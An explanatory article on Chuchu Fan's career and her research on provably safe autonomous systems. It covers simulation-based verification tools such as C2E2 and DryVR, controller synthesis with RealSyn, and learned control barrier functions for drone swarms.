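# Chuchu Fan's career and research on provably safe autonomous systems

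## Education, appointments and honors

Chuchu Fan is an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on proving that autonomous systems are safe. These are machines, such as drones, satellites and self-driving cars, that use software to choose their own actions. Manufacturers mostly look for dangerous behavior by testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every case included in its model of the machine. Fan founded and leads the Reliable Autonomous Systems Lab at MIT (REALM), where she develops such proofs and software to find them.

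Fan's work is motivated by a concern about scale. "A single design defect can wreak havoc across thousands of deployed instances," she wrote in *Verification and Synthesis Algorithms for Safe Autonomy* (2019), the abstract of a talk at the University of Maryland, and she opened the abstracts of at least two later talks with the same words. As a hypothetical example, a fault that appears once in a million hours of driving will almost certainly escape a test program of ten thousand hours, but a fleet of a hundred thousand cars, each driven for an hour a day, would meet it about every ten days. MIT's *Designing Safe and Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2023), a profile of Fan, uses an expensive flaw in computer hardware as background. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor made errors in division. Intel wrote off $475 million on recalls and replacements, then invested heavily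 in mathematical checking of its later chips.

### What a proof of safety covers

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model covers. Automatic emergency braking makes a simple example. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. Its controller, the rule or program that turns what a machine senses into what it does next, has to decide when to brake. Suppose the brakes take a time *t* to respond and then slow the car at a constant rate *a*. The car needs a distance of

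*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, that comes to 4 + 25 = 29 metres. A controller that always starts to brake one metre earlier than the formula requires will stop the car short of the obstacle at any speed, as long as the sensors pick up the obstacle in time. The algebra is the proof, and it holds for all the speeds between the ones a test driver would try.

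Verification checks whether a given design meets a requirement. In the braking example, the distance has already been chosen, and the engineer either proves it is long enough or finds a speed at which it is too short. Synthesis constructs a controller that meets the requirement, so the engineer starts from "never touch the obstacle" and computes the braking distance.

Either way, the result is only as reliable as the model. On a wet road, the same brakes might slow the car at 4 metres per second squared. The theorem would still be true, because it assumes a dry road, but the car that began to react 30 metres from the obstacle would hit it at almost 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h.

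The braking car is also a very small hybrid system, one that moves continuously but also switches between distinct modes, such as cruising and braking. Realistic hybrid systems have many variables, and often equations that nobody can solve on paper. In her doctoral dissertation, *Formal methods for safe autonomy*, Fan (2019) points out that verification and synthesis are undecidable for typical models of this sort, meaning that no algorithm can settle every instance. Researchers therefore approximate. A common approach is to compute a larger set that is sure to contain the system's reachable set, which is the set of all states it can get into from a given set of starting states. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains any, the question stays open, because the design may be faulty or the approximation may be too loose.

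A sound method never classifies an unsafe system as safe, provided its assumptions hold. It may well fail to verify a safe design, and much of the technical effort in the field goes into making such failures rarer.

### Illinois

Fan earned a bachelor's degree in automation from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2013. The same year, she joined Sayan Mitra's research group at the Coordinated Science Laboratory (CSL) of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where she earned a master's degree in 2016 and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering in 2019.

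Mitra's warm recollections come from articles celebrating prizes, but they are specific about how Fan worked. In *CSL alum ChuChu Fan wins PhD Thesis Award* (2020), Mitra told Roehrs that Fan came back within a week whenever they discussed an idea at the whiteboard. Sometimes she had a proof that the idea worked, typically with running code. "More often" she had a counterexample that exposed a gap in the intuition. A counterexample is a real result in this field because a single failure disproves a guarantee. Mitra told Ormond much the same story for *Illinois ECE graduate receives prestigious ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award* (2021), adding that Fan attacked each conjecture "ferociously".

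Mitra also described Fan as deliberate in developing ideas, impatient in carrying them out, and uncompromising about small details even after the work had begun to attract notice. By graduation she had published five papers at Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a leading conference on formal methods, which Mitra called unusual. Mitra hoped she would push engineering practice and the certification of critical systems toward rigorous algorithms. Fan told Roehrs that the most valuable thing a doctoral student can build is mutual trust with an advisor.

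Besides Mitra, Fan's close collaborators included the graduate students Zhenqi Huang and Hussein Sibai and the professors Mahesh Viswanathan of Illinois, Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford and Scott Smolka of Stony Brook, according to Ormond. The earliest honors listed in MIT School of Engineering's *Chuchu Fan* are the Robert Bosch Best Verification Award at the CPSWeek conferences in 2015 and a place among the best-paper finalists at the EMSOFT conference on embedded software in 2016. Illinois gave her several research awards between 2017 and 2019, and CSL gave her its PhD Thesis Award in 2020.

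Fan's dissertation, *Formal methods for safe autonomy: Data-driven verification, synthesis, and applications*, is dated 21 November 2019. Mitra chaired the committee of control theorists and computer scientists, whose other members were Daniel Liberzon, Richard Murray, William Sanders and Viswanathan. Fan set out to show that formal methods can provide trustworthy assurance for real autonomous products. One part of the thesis covers using simulation data to verify hybrid systems. Another covers synthesizing controllers for linear systems (those whose equations only scale and add variables) with many dimensions and outside disturbances. Fan claimed that the techniques were sound and had "relative completeness", meaning roughly that under stated conditions a method will eventually reach an answer. The test cases included satellite control, driver-assistance maneuvers and a set of Toyota engine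 control models that nobody had verified before.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published Fan's dissertation as a 184-page book, *Formal Methods for Safe Autonomy*, in October 2024. It is intended for practitioners and for researchers in companies, universities and government. The dissertation's abstract describes synthesis for linear systems, while the publisher's description of the book refers to controllers for nonlinear systems, a much harder class that includes most vehicles. Fan had worked on that extension in the year after the doctorate.

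### Caltech and MIT

Fan was a postdoctoral scholar in the Department of Computing and Mathematical Sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) from 2019 to 2020. Her biographies don't list her supervisor there. Murray, a Caltech professor, served on her dissertation committee, but that isn't evidence that he supervised her postdoc.

On 7 May 2020, Fan gave an online seminar at Caltech, *Fast and Guaranteed Safe Controller Synthesis for Dynamical Systems*, on building controllers in two parts. The reference trajectory is the path the machine would follow if nothing disturbed it, and the tracking controller keeps steering the machine back toward that path. An engineer can design the two parts separately because the method bounds in advance how far the machine can stray. If a drone never strays more than half a metre, the planner can treat every wall as half a metre thicker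 and the drone as a single point. This gives a "reach-avoid" guarantee, meaning that from every starting state in a given set, the machine reaches its goal without touching an obstacle. Fan, Kristina Miller and Mitra published a paper with nearly the same title, on nonlinear vehicle models, at CAV in 2020. Their co-authorship suggests that the main work of the Caltech year continued the Illinois collaboration.

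In August 2020 Fan joined MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AeroAstro) as an assistant professor. She is also a principal investigator in the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (LIDS), which brings together MIT researchers in control, optimization and related mathematics.

The move coincided with a change in how Fan described her work. In the Maryland abstract of April 2019, she asked whether formal methods and control theory could replace trial and error. In her lecture for the CSL thesis award in the fall of 2020, she added machine learning to those tools and closed with recent work on certifying systems that learn. By April 2021 she was treating learning as a problem as well as a tool. In *Building Dependable and Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Fan (2021) called learning-based methods "extremely brittle in practice" and proposed safety certificates, mathematical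 functions that can prove a controller safe, as the remedy. REALM's stated mission is to answer two questions, how to know whether a given autonomous system will accomplish its mission safely and how to use safety considerations to design better ones. These are again questions of verification and synthesis, but the main object of study is now learned software.

Describing the ambition to MIT in 2023, Fan said, "At REALM, we give every machine learning algorithm a proof." By the definitions above, that would mean that every algorithm the lab produces has a guarantee covering every case in the model, a much higher standard than good performance in experiments.

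MIT still described Fan as an assistant professor in June 2023. In August 2026, MIT AeroAstro listed her as "Associate Professor (pre-tenure)". Unlike many American universities, MIT does not grant tenure together with promotion to associate professor, so the title alone does not imply a permanent post. MIT AeroAstro's *The tenured engineers of 2026* (2026) lists ten faculty members, including Zachary Cordero and Carmen Guerra-Garcia from Fan's department, but not Fan. She has held the department's Wilson chair for assistant professors, and MIT Professional Education's *Chuchu Fan* also lists the School of Engineering's Leonardo Career Development Chair. She is the lead instructor of a professional course on AI in robotics, according to Machine Design's *Chuchu Fan*.

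### Prizes and grants

Fan's best-known honor is the 2020 ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award, which ACM gives each year for the best dissertation or dissertations in computer science and engineering. The award includes $20,000 and publication in the ACM Books series, which is how her thesis became a book. Fan was the first Illinois PhD to win it. In its citation, on the page *Chuchu Fan*, ACM credits her with the first data-driven algorithms for bounded verification (proofs that cover a fixed stretch of time) of nonlinear hybrid systems and the first verification algorithm for systems whose models are incomplete. ACM also praises her controller synthesis and mentions a patent and a startup. It particularly emphasized a demonstration that verification could handle an industrial-size problem.

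Ralf Jung, who received one of that year's two honorable mentions, proved a large part of the programming language Rust safe and wrote the proof in Coq, a program that checks each logical step. Rust is itself a formal object, whereas Fan's theorems concern engines and vehicles, which have to be modeled with equations. An error in those equations can invalidate the guarantee, and no proof checker would catch it. Fan told MIT that she took the prize as recognition from computer scientists that strong guarantees are essential for safety-critical systems.

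In 2026, Fan was one of five recipients of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's Early Academic Career Award. The award goes to academics less than seven years past their highest degree whose contributions have had a major impact on robotics or automation, and it comes with $1,000, a plaque and a certificate, according to the society's *Early Academic Career Award in Robotics and Automation*. The citation in the society's *2026 IEEE RAS Award Recipients Announced* honors Fan's contributions to "safe learning-based control, verification and testing for autonomous robot systems", so it covers the MIT work, whereas the ACM prize covered only the thesis. Somil Bansal of Stanford, another recipient, also won for work on safety-critical control.

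MIT AeroAstro also lists Fan as one of MIT Technology Review's Innovators Under 35 for 2021, an honor for people who develop new technology or find creative uses for existing technology. Fan is not on the annual global list of 35 people that MIT Technology Review (2021) announced that June. The magazine also runs regional editions, including ones for China and Asia Pacific (MIT Technology Review, *Innovators Under 35*), and the honor probably came from one of those.

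Three of Fan's other awards are research grants, which agencies give largely on the strength of a proposal and the applicant's promise. In January 2023 she received a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and a Young Investigator award from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. She received a Young Investigator award from the Office of Naval Research in 2025. All three programs support academics near the start of their careers, and Harvard SEAS's *Two SEAS faculty receive NSF CAREER awards* describes CAREER recipients as faculty who could become role models in both research and teaching. Fan's CAREER grant, number 2238030, helped fund *Learning safe control for multi-robot systems*, a survey in *Annual Reviews in Control* of how teams of robots can learn to operate safely, how engineers can verify what the robots have learned, and which problems remain open.

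## Doctoral research on proving safety from simulations

A simulation, like a road test, follows only one run from one exact starting state, but a drone that may start anywhere within half a metre of a given point has infinitely many possible starting states. Most of Fan's doctoral research dealt with this problem. If runs that start close together provably stay close together, one simulation gives information about all the runs that start nearby.

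Parasara Sridhar Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan had published the basic procedure in 2013, the year Fan joined Mitra's group. It needs a starting set, a set of unsafe states and a time limit:

1. Choose a state in the starting set and simulate the machine from it.
2. Widen the simulated run into a tube that contains every run starting within a distance *d* of the chosen state.
3. Compare the tube with the unsafe states. If they don't overlap, this part of the starting set is safe. If the simulated run itself enters the unsafe states, the machine is unsafe and the run is a counterexample.
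4. If the tube overlaps the unsafe states but the simulated run stays clear of them, split this part of the starting set into smaller pieces and repeat.

The width of the tube comes from a discrepancy function, an upper bound on how far apart two runs can drift, given their starting distance. At every moment, the bound must be at least as large as the true distance between the runs, which makes the method sound. It must also shrink to zero as the two starting states come together, so that splitting eventually produces tubes as thin as necessary. This second condition gives relative completeness, meaning the procedure is certain to finish if some run is unsafe or if all runs are safe by some margin, however small. If a design is safe with no margin, the procedure could keep splitting forever.

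A common form of the bound is *d*·*K*·e^(γ*t*), where *K* and γ are constants and *t* is time. With *d* = 0.5 metres, *K* = 1.2 and γ = 0.1 per second, the tube's radius after 10 seconds is 0.5 × 1.2 × e ≈ 1.63 metres. If the simulated drone is 1 metre from a wall at that moment, the tube overlaps the wall, so it is unclear whether the drone is safe. Halving *d* cuts the radius to 0.82 metres, and the tube no longer reaches the wall.

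Splitting quickly increases the number of simulations, because halving the range of each of *n* variables creates 2^*n* pieces. If γ were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the radius would be 89 metres, and it would take seven rounds of halving to bring it under 1 metre. For a machine with five variables, that could require 34 billion simulations. The method is therefore practical only with a tight bound.

### Computing the bound from the equations

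At first, users of the procedure had to supply the discrepancy function themselves, which is hard for most nonlinear machines. A formula based on a Lipschitz constant *L* works for nearly all of them, but its bound is far too loose. *L* limits how much the machine's rate of change can differ between two states, per unit of distance between them, so two runs that start *d* apart are at most *d*·e^(*Lt*) apart after time *t*. Because *L* is never negative, this bound cannot shrink, even when the runs converge. For example, if a variable decays at a rate equal to its own size, two runs that start 0.5 apart are about 0.00002 apart after 10 seconds, but *L* is 1, so the bound is about 11,000.

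In *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015), Fan and Mitra showed how to compute a much tighter bound automatically. They used the Jacobian *J*, a matrix that records how each variable's rate of change responds to a small change in each of the variables. Its symmetric part is (*J* + *J*ᵀ)/2, the average of the matrix and its mirror image across the diagonal. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of this symmetric part, the squared distance between two nearby runs changes at a rate of at most 2λ times itself, so the distance grows no faster than e^(λ*t*). Unlike *L*, λ can be negative. It is −1 in the decaying example, where the bound equals the true distance.

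In a nonlinear system the Jacobian changes from state to state, so the algorithm works in short time steps. It first uses the Lipschitz bound, whose looseness matters little over a short step, to find a rough region containing all the nearby runs. It then computes λ at the center of the region and adds an allowance for how much the Jacobian varies across it. The result determines how much the tube widens or narrows during that step. Fan and Mitra proved that the bounds for each step combine into a valid discrepancy function, so the procedure remains sound and relatively complete.

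The eigenvalue can still overstate how far runs drift apart when a machine oscillates. Fan and Mitra gave the example of two variables that trace an ellipse, with one changing at a rate three times the other's value. Runs of this system never drift far apart, yet λ is 1, which would inflate the tube 22,000-fold in 10 seconds. Stretching one axis turns the ellipse into a circle and reduces the inflation to a constant factor of √3, about 1.7. The tube grows by such a factor each time the algorithm applies the stretch, so they advised keeping the same coordinates over several steps.

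The Illinois group built the algorithm into C2E2, a verification tool first released in 2014. C2E2 handles hybrid systems one mode at a time, using the states that the machine can occupy when it leaves one mode as the starting set for the next. Its simulations have guaranteed error limits, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

### The Toyota engine

In 2014, researchers at Toyota and their colleagues published a series of increasingly realistic engine control models as a challenge to the verification community. The controller has to keep the air-to-fuel ratio near a target because the ratio affects emissions, fuel economy and torque. Other groups had found runs that broke the requirements, but failing to find such runs doesn't prove that the controller always meets them.

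*Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, presented by Duggirala, Fan and colleagues at CAV in 2015, reported what they believed was the first verification of any model in the series. They used C2E2 with Fan and Mitra's automatic bound to prove that, in normal driving, the ratio stays within 5% of its target of 14.7 from the 9th second to the 20th. The proof took 50 simulations and about ten and a half minutes. C2E2 also refuted stricter requirements. For example, it took two simulations and 24 seconds to show that the ratio can stray more than 2% from the target during startup. Flow\*, a rival tool that in principle handles equations of this kind, could not verify the model.

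The proof covers the third model in the series, a simplified version with four modes and only polynomial equations. It holds for a limited range of starting states and for two sets of driver behavior from the benchmark. The more realistic models include time delays and look-up tables, which C2E2 could not process, and the group also left out requirements that add up errors over time. The 2015 result is therefore narrower than the claim in Fan's dissertation, which refers to a "suite" of Toyota models. Roohi, Wang and colleagues analyzed the most complicated model, including its delays and tables, in *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark* (2017). Their result was statistical and covered at least 98% of the possible initial operating conditions.

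The C2E2 result was still an advance, since it covered every run from the chosen starting states of a highly nonlinear model that an industrial company considered hard. Fan's group won the Bosch prize in 2015 for a workshop paper on this engine work, according to Mitra's *Curriculum Vitae*. Two of the Toyota researchers, James Kapinski and Xiaoqing Jin, then joined Fan and Mitra on the paper about tighter reachable sets, a best-paper finalist at EMSOFT in 2016.

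### DryVR and machines without equations

C2E2 needs equations, which carmakers often can't write down cleanly because a vehicle model may combine simulation code, block diagrams and hand-tuned tables. In *DRYVR*, Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) proposed splitting such a system into two parts. The rules for switching between modes are usually short, readable software, and DryVR takes them as a graph of allowed switches and their timing. It treats the physics as a black box that can only be run.

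Without equations there is no Jacobian, so DryVR learns the bound from data. It starts from the same formula as before, which says that the distance between two runs, divided by their starting distance, is at most *K*·e^(γ*t*). Taking logarithms gives

ln(distance at time *t* / starting distance) ≤ γ*t* + ln *K*.

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope γ. On a plot of the left-hand side against time, each pair of simulated runs gives one point at each moment. DryVR looks for a low line that lies above every point. In the drone example, with *K* = 1.2 and γ = 0.1, the line starts at 0.18 and reaches 1.18 after 10 seconds. Finding the line is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

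A line above all the sampled points may still fall below points that nobody sampled. Fan and colleagues used a result from the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning to limit that risk. If the tool draws at least

*k* ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

points independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the line fails on less than a fraction ε of all points. For ε = δ = 0.01 this comes to 461 points. The argument is that if a line fails on more than a fraction ε of the points, each independent draw has a chance greater than ε of exposing it. The chance that all *k* draws miss is below (1 − ε)^*k*, which is at most δ.

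In practice, DryVR needed few simulations. Fan and colleagues learned bounds for dozens of modes and validated them on 1,000 new runs. The bounds were correct on 96% of the points after more than 10 training runs, and on over 99.9% after more than 20.

DryVR verified a Toyota engine model on a laptop in 217.4 seconds. The model was fuller than the one C2E2 had handled, and the requirement was to keep the air-fuel ratio between 14.6 and 14.8 after four seconds in normal mode. DryVR also checked an overtaking maneuver in which car A started between positions −1 and 1 along the road. It found the maneuver safe when car B started between 14 and 16 and unsafe when B started between 4 and 6.5, taking less than four minutes for each result. The team also proved a condition under which, if one maneuver is safe, any number of repetitions is safe too. This matters because the basic method covers only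 a fixed period.

### How strong DryVR's guarantee is

DryVR's soundness theorem guarantees that a "safe" verdict is correct, provided every learned bound is a true discrepancy function. Sampling can show, at best, that a bound probably holds on all but a small fraction of points, and a single run in that fraction could end in a collision. The risks also add up over a maneuver. The switching graph for overtaking has 12 nodes, and DryVR learns bounds as it works through them. If 12 bounds each had a 1% chance of missing their target accuracy, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 12%.

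The sampling formula also assumes that the points are independent, which DryVR's are far from being. Each run supplies between 100 and 10,000 points, all on one curve, and the same run appears in many pairs. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, which at 1,000 moments each makes 190,000 points, but the tool has chosen only 20 starting states at random. Twenty independent draws with δ = 0.01 would only guarantee an error below 23%. The 99.9% figure is therefore a measurement on the modes the team tested, and the formula does not explain it. In their overview of the method, *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017) applied the formula to starting states instead of points. By that count, 1% error with 99% confidence would take 461 simulations for each bound, but they considered a few dozen adequate in practice.

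The printed proof also has a smaller gap. The proof bounds the probability that a line fixed in advance fits all the sampled points by chance, but DryVR uses those points to choose its line. Standard results for fitting two parameters raise the required number of samples from 461 to about 660.

The collisions that DryVR finds by simulation do not depend on the learned bound. Before it tries to verify a system, the tool generates random runs, and any run that enters the unsafe states is a counterexample. The counterexample still depends on the simulator modeling the car accurately.

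The overview also showed that the method can estimate how severe a collision could be, as well as whether one is possible. In one study, two cars travel at 30 metres per second, the front car brakes, and the driver or computer behind reacts after a delay. The team divided gaps of 40 to 50 metres and delays of 0.7 to 2.4 seconds into 170 combinations, and for each one DryVR either reported no collision or computed a worst-case collision speed. With a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a delay of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, that speed was 17.5 metres per second. Fan and colleagues then weighted the results by how often each gap and delay occurs, which gave an average of 2.86 metres per second. Carmakers could use this kind of average when they assign safety levels under the ISO 26262 standard. The calculation treats gap and delay as independent, so it would understate the risk if inattentive drivers also tend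 to follow closely.

ACM credits DryVR with applications to dozens of systems, including medical devices and controllers based on neural networks.

### RealSyn: building a safe controller

RealSyn, the last major tool of Fan's doctorate, constructs controllers. Fan, Mathur and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Controller Synthesis Made Real*. It combines a planned path with a tracking controller, the design that Fan later presented in her Caltech seminar. RealSyn applies to linear systems that move in discrete time steps, with a limited disturbance such as wind at each step.

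Designing both parts together leads to equations whose degree grows with the number of time steps, and these quickly become too hard to solve. RealSyn avoids them because of a cancellation. At each step the machine's state *x* becomes *Ax* + *Bu* + *w*, where *u* is the control input, *w* is the disturbance, and *A* and *B* are fixed matrices. The tracking controller adds a correction *K*(*x* − *x*ref) to the planned input, where *x*ref is the planned state and *K* is now a matrix. Subtracting the plan from the actual motion leaves an equation for the tracking error *e*:

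*e*[*t*+1] = (*A* + *BK*)*e*[*t*] + *w*[*t*].

The planned path cancels out, so the limits on the error are the same whichever path the machine follows. Before any planning, RealSyn can therefore compute the size of an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that encloses the error. Suppose the tracking controller halves the error at each step, the initial error is at most 1 metre and the wind adds at most 0.1 metres per step. After three steps the error is at most 0.125 + 0.175 = 0.3 metres, and in the long run the limit approaches 0.2 metres.

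RealSyn then looks for a path along which these ellipsoids miss every obstacle and end inside the goal. It puts boxes around the ellipsoids, which turns the problem into a logical combination of linear inequalities, and passes it to a general-purpose solver. If no path works for a large group of starting states, RealSyn tries smaller groups until its controllers cover the whole starting set. Any controller it returns is correct for the model, even with disturbances. However, it is guaranteed to find a controller when one exists only if there is some margin for error and no disturbance.

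Fan and colleagues tested RealSyn on 24 problems with three solvers, and at least one solver finished each problem within an hour. The fastest solver took 7.7 seconds on a platoon of ten cars, a problem with 20 variables. The largest problem had 84 variables and took less than 9 seconds, but it only required the system to stay inside a box. Steering three cars past obstacles to a common goal involved 12 variables but took at least eight minutes. The closest competing tool, TuLiP, failed on most of the problems, and its developers confirmed that it often needs hours for systems with four variables.

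*Controller Synthesis for Linear System With Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2021), published after Fan moved to MIT, presented a second version that was 2 to 150 times faster on most of its ten test problems and solved each of them within two minutes. Both versions model time in discrete steps. The proof applies only at those steps, so a fast vehicle could clip a corner between two of them unless the designer leaves extra room. Fan, Miller and Mitra extended the approach to nonlinear vehicles in a separate tool, FACTEST, which they released in 2020.

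### The patent and the startup

ACM names neither the patent nor the startup in its citation. The patent on Fan's sensitivity analysis is US 10,061,876, *Bounded verification through discrepancy computations*. Its inventors, Mitra, Fan and Zhenqi Huang, filed it in December 2015, the same year as Fan and Mitra's paper on the automatic bound, and the patent office issued it in August 2018. It covers a system that simulates a nonlinear model from sampled starting states, bounds the distance between neighboring runs and checks whether the resulting tube overlaps the unsafe states.

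The startup formed to commercialize the analysis is almost certainly Rational CyPhy, which Mitra and Viswanathan founded to make tools for checking the software in autonomous vehicles. In *Prof. Sayan Mitra is making a difference* (Nash, 2016), Mitra described its technique as using small amounts of data to estimate how much a car's behavior can change as physical conditions vary, which is sensitivity analysis. The NSF awarded the two founders $150,000 in December 2015 for research on data-driven analysis of control software. Neither Nash nor the company's entry in the University of Illinois Research Park directory lists Fan as a founder.

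## Neural networks trained together with safety certificates

C2E2 and DryVR check controllers that engineers have already designed, and RealSyn builds new ones only for machines described by linear equations. At MIT, Fan turned to neural network controllers, which are programs with many numbers that are adjusted during training. Because nobody can show that a controller is safe just by inspecting those numbers, her group trains a second network alongside it to serve as a safety certificate, a function that can be used to prove the controller safe.

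REALM works on three kinds of certificate, according to MIT's *Certified Learning for Control*, and has written a survey of them for *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*. A Lyapunov function acts like stored energy that always decreases, which proves that a machine settles at its target. A contraction metric is a measure of distance under which neighboring runs converge, which proves that a controller can bring a machine back to a planned path. Barrier functions prove that a machine stays out of dangerous states, and most of Fan's work on teams of robots uses them.

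### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h* gives every state of the machine a number. It has to meet three conditions:

1. *h* is zero or more on every state where the machine may start.
2. *h* is negative on every dangerous state.
3. Wherever *h* is zero or more, the controller keeps d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0. Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* does.

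The third condition lets *h* fall, but only more slowly as it nears zero, and at zero *h* may not fall. A machine that starts with *h* at zero or above therefore keeps it there and never reaches a dangerous state. Aaron Ames and colleagues proved this in 2014.

For example, suppose a robot at position *x* is driving toward a wall at position 10, measured in metres, with *h* = 10 − *x* and α(*h*) = *h*. At speed *v*, *h* falls at the rate *v*, so the third condition becomes *v* ≤ 10 − *x*. The robot may drive at up to 6 metres per second when it is 6 metres from the wall, and at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away. If it starts at *x* = 0 and always drives at the limit, it is about half a metre from the wall after three seconds and never reaches it.

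This choice of *h* works only if the robot can change speed instantly. A robot moving at 6 metres per second that can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second needs 18 metres to stop, but has only 6 metres left. A valid function has to subtract the stopping distance, for example *h* = 10 − *x* − *v*²/(2*a*), where *a* is the robot's maximum deceleration. For a drone that tilts, accelerates and flies near other drones, a valid function is extremely difficult to find by hand.

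### A certificate for every drone

In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021), Qin, Zhang and colleagues, including Fan as senior author, trained neural networks to find the certificate function and the controller together. A single certificate for a whole team would have to take in every drone's state. Their drone model has eight state variables, so a certificate for 1,024 drones would need 8,192 inputs and would not work for 1,025 drones.

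Qin and colleagues instead gave each drone its own barrier function, which depends only on its own state and the states of nearby drones. They proved that if every drone's function meets the three conditions, no two drones ever come too close. A near-collision is a dangerous state for both drones, so either drone's barrier function is enough to rule it out. However, the rate at which a drone's barrier function changes depends partly on how its neighbors move, so the proof for each drone relies on the others following the same rules. Qin and colleagues compare this arrangement to a contract.

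A drone's number of neighbors changes during a flight, but an ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed size. The network from Fan's group converts each neighbor's state into a list of features and keeps only the largest value of each feature across all neighbors. The resulting list has the same length however many neighbors there are, so drones trained in a group of eight can fly in a group of any size.

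Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the current networks violate the conditions. Each sampled state can add to it in three ways:

- a starting state adds max(0, γ − *h*);
- a dangerous state adds max(0, γ + *h*);
- a state with *h* ≥ 0 adds max(0, γ − d*h*/d*t* − α(*h*)).

The margin γ is 0.01. If the network wrongly gives a dangerous state the value 0.3, the loss rises by 0.31, and if it gives −0.3, the loss does not change. Another term penalizes the controller for deviating from a conventional controller that heads for the goal, because otherwise a drone could stay safe by not moving. The computer adjusts both networks to reduce the loss, flies the simulated drones with the updated controller, collects new states and repeats until the loss stops falling.

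This produces a candidate certificate, a learned function that meets the conditions on sampled states but has not been proved to meet them everywhere. Qin and colleagues therefore had the software check, at every time step during flight, whether the drone's intended action satisfies the third condition. If it doesn't, the software searches for a small change to the action that would satisfy it, and stops after a set number of attempts if it finds none.

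The group trained the networks with eight drones, then copied them to extra drones to simulate up to 1,024 in a maze and a tunnel. The group's safety rate is the average share of drones at a safe distance at any given moment.

| Test | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 8 drones | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Maze, 32 drones | 99.87% | 98.69% |
| Maze, 1,024 drones | 99.56% | 97.41% |
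| Tunnel, 1,024 drones | 99.46% | 97.27% |

In the largest maze test, four or five of the 1,024 drones were too close to something at a typical moment. Without the correction, which intervened on about 17% of the steps, 26 or 27 were. The number of drones that collided at least once could be much higher, since the four or five may have changed from moment to moment.

The four competing methods did much worse with 32 agents. Two of them were MAMPS, which switches to a backup controller when the learned one is unsafe, and S2M2, a motion planner that Fan had helped to develop. The other two, PIC and MADDPG, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They received 1,000 times as much training data as the new method but, unlike it, did not have the exact equations of motion, so the comparison was not entirely even. Simulating 32 drones once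 took about 200 seconds with the learned barrier function and would have taken more than 70 hours with one that other researchers had designed by hand.

### GCBF+

In 2023, Fan's group published a version that uses graphs, followed by a much better one in 2024. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) represents a team of drones as a graph, whose points are the drones and the spots where their laser range-finders hit obstacles. Links connect each drone to every point within its sensing radius. The 2021 neural network could not tell drones from obstacles, even though only another drone will help to avoid a collision.

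A neighbor's influence on *h* fades to zero at the edge of the sensing radius, so *h* doesn't jump when a drone comes into range. Zhang and colleagues used this smoothness to prove that one barrier function, if it meets the conditions, certifies a team of any size. Their 2023 proof had covered only one fixed team size at a time, so a certificate for 8 drones did not formally apply to a team of 1,000.

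They also changed how the networks learn which states are safe. A drone heading for a wall at full speed may be unable to stop in time, even though it has not yet crashed. The earlier methods counted such states as safe, which requires a barrier function that cannot exist. GCBF+ runs the current controller forward, for 32 steps in most of the tests, and labels a state safe only if no collision follows. At 0.03 seconds per step, that covers about one second of flight, so the label is still an approximation. When the group cut the look-ahead to four steps, the safety rate dropped.

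Another change removed a conflict between safety and progress in the training. The 2021 controller learned to imitate one that headed straight for the goal, even where that was unsafe. The GCBF+ controller instead imitates, of the actions that satisfy the barrier condition, the one closest to the goal-seeking action. The loss can then fall to zero, and the group dropped the in-flight correction, which in the 2023 version had required drones to exchange their intended actions.

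Zhang and colleagues used a stricter safety rate, the share of agents that never collide during a run of 4,096 steps, or about two minutes. After training with 8 agents, GCBF+ kept this rate above 80% with more than 1,000, so up to about 200 of 1,024 agents could have collided at some point. These tests were deliberately crowded, with 128 times as many agents in the same space. In a roomier test on flat ground, with 16 times the area and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the 1,024 agents reached their goals without colliding.

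GCBF+ had the best success rate in the obstacle tests, and its lead was largest for vehicles with nonlinear dynamics. With a realistic model of a small drone, its success rate was 45 percentage points higher than that of InforMARL, the strongest reinforcement learning method in the comparison. But in dense crowds fewer GCBF+ agents reached their goals, because they blocked one another and the controller could not resolve the deadlock. Nearly all the InforMARL agents reached their goals, but with many more collisions.

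A hand-designed barrier function that accounts for limited acceleration did better on safety alone. In a test with simple linear equations, it kept nearly 100% of agents free of collisions, but few reached their goals because they braked hard so often. Some agents still collided despite the method's safety proof, probably because the proof assumes continuous time and the simulation moved in steps.

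The group then flew palm-sized drones called Crazyflies. Six of them swapped places across a circle in 32 trials without a collision, and all eight trials with large fixed obstacles succeeded. Eight drones also swapped places. In other flights, the drones avoided an obstacle that a person moved at random, and four landed on moving ground robots. A laptop did the main computations, and the software simulated the laser readings from the drones' known positions.

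### Learning whole tasks

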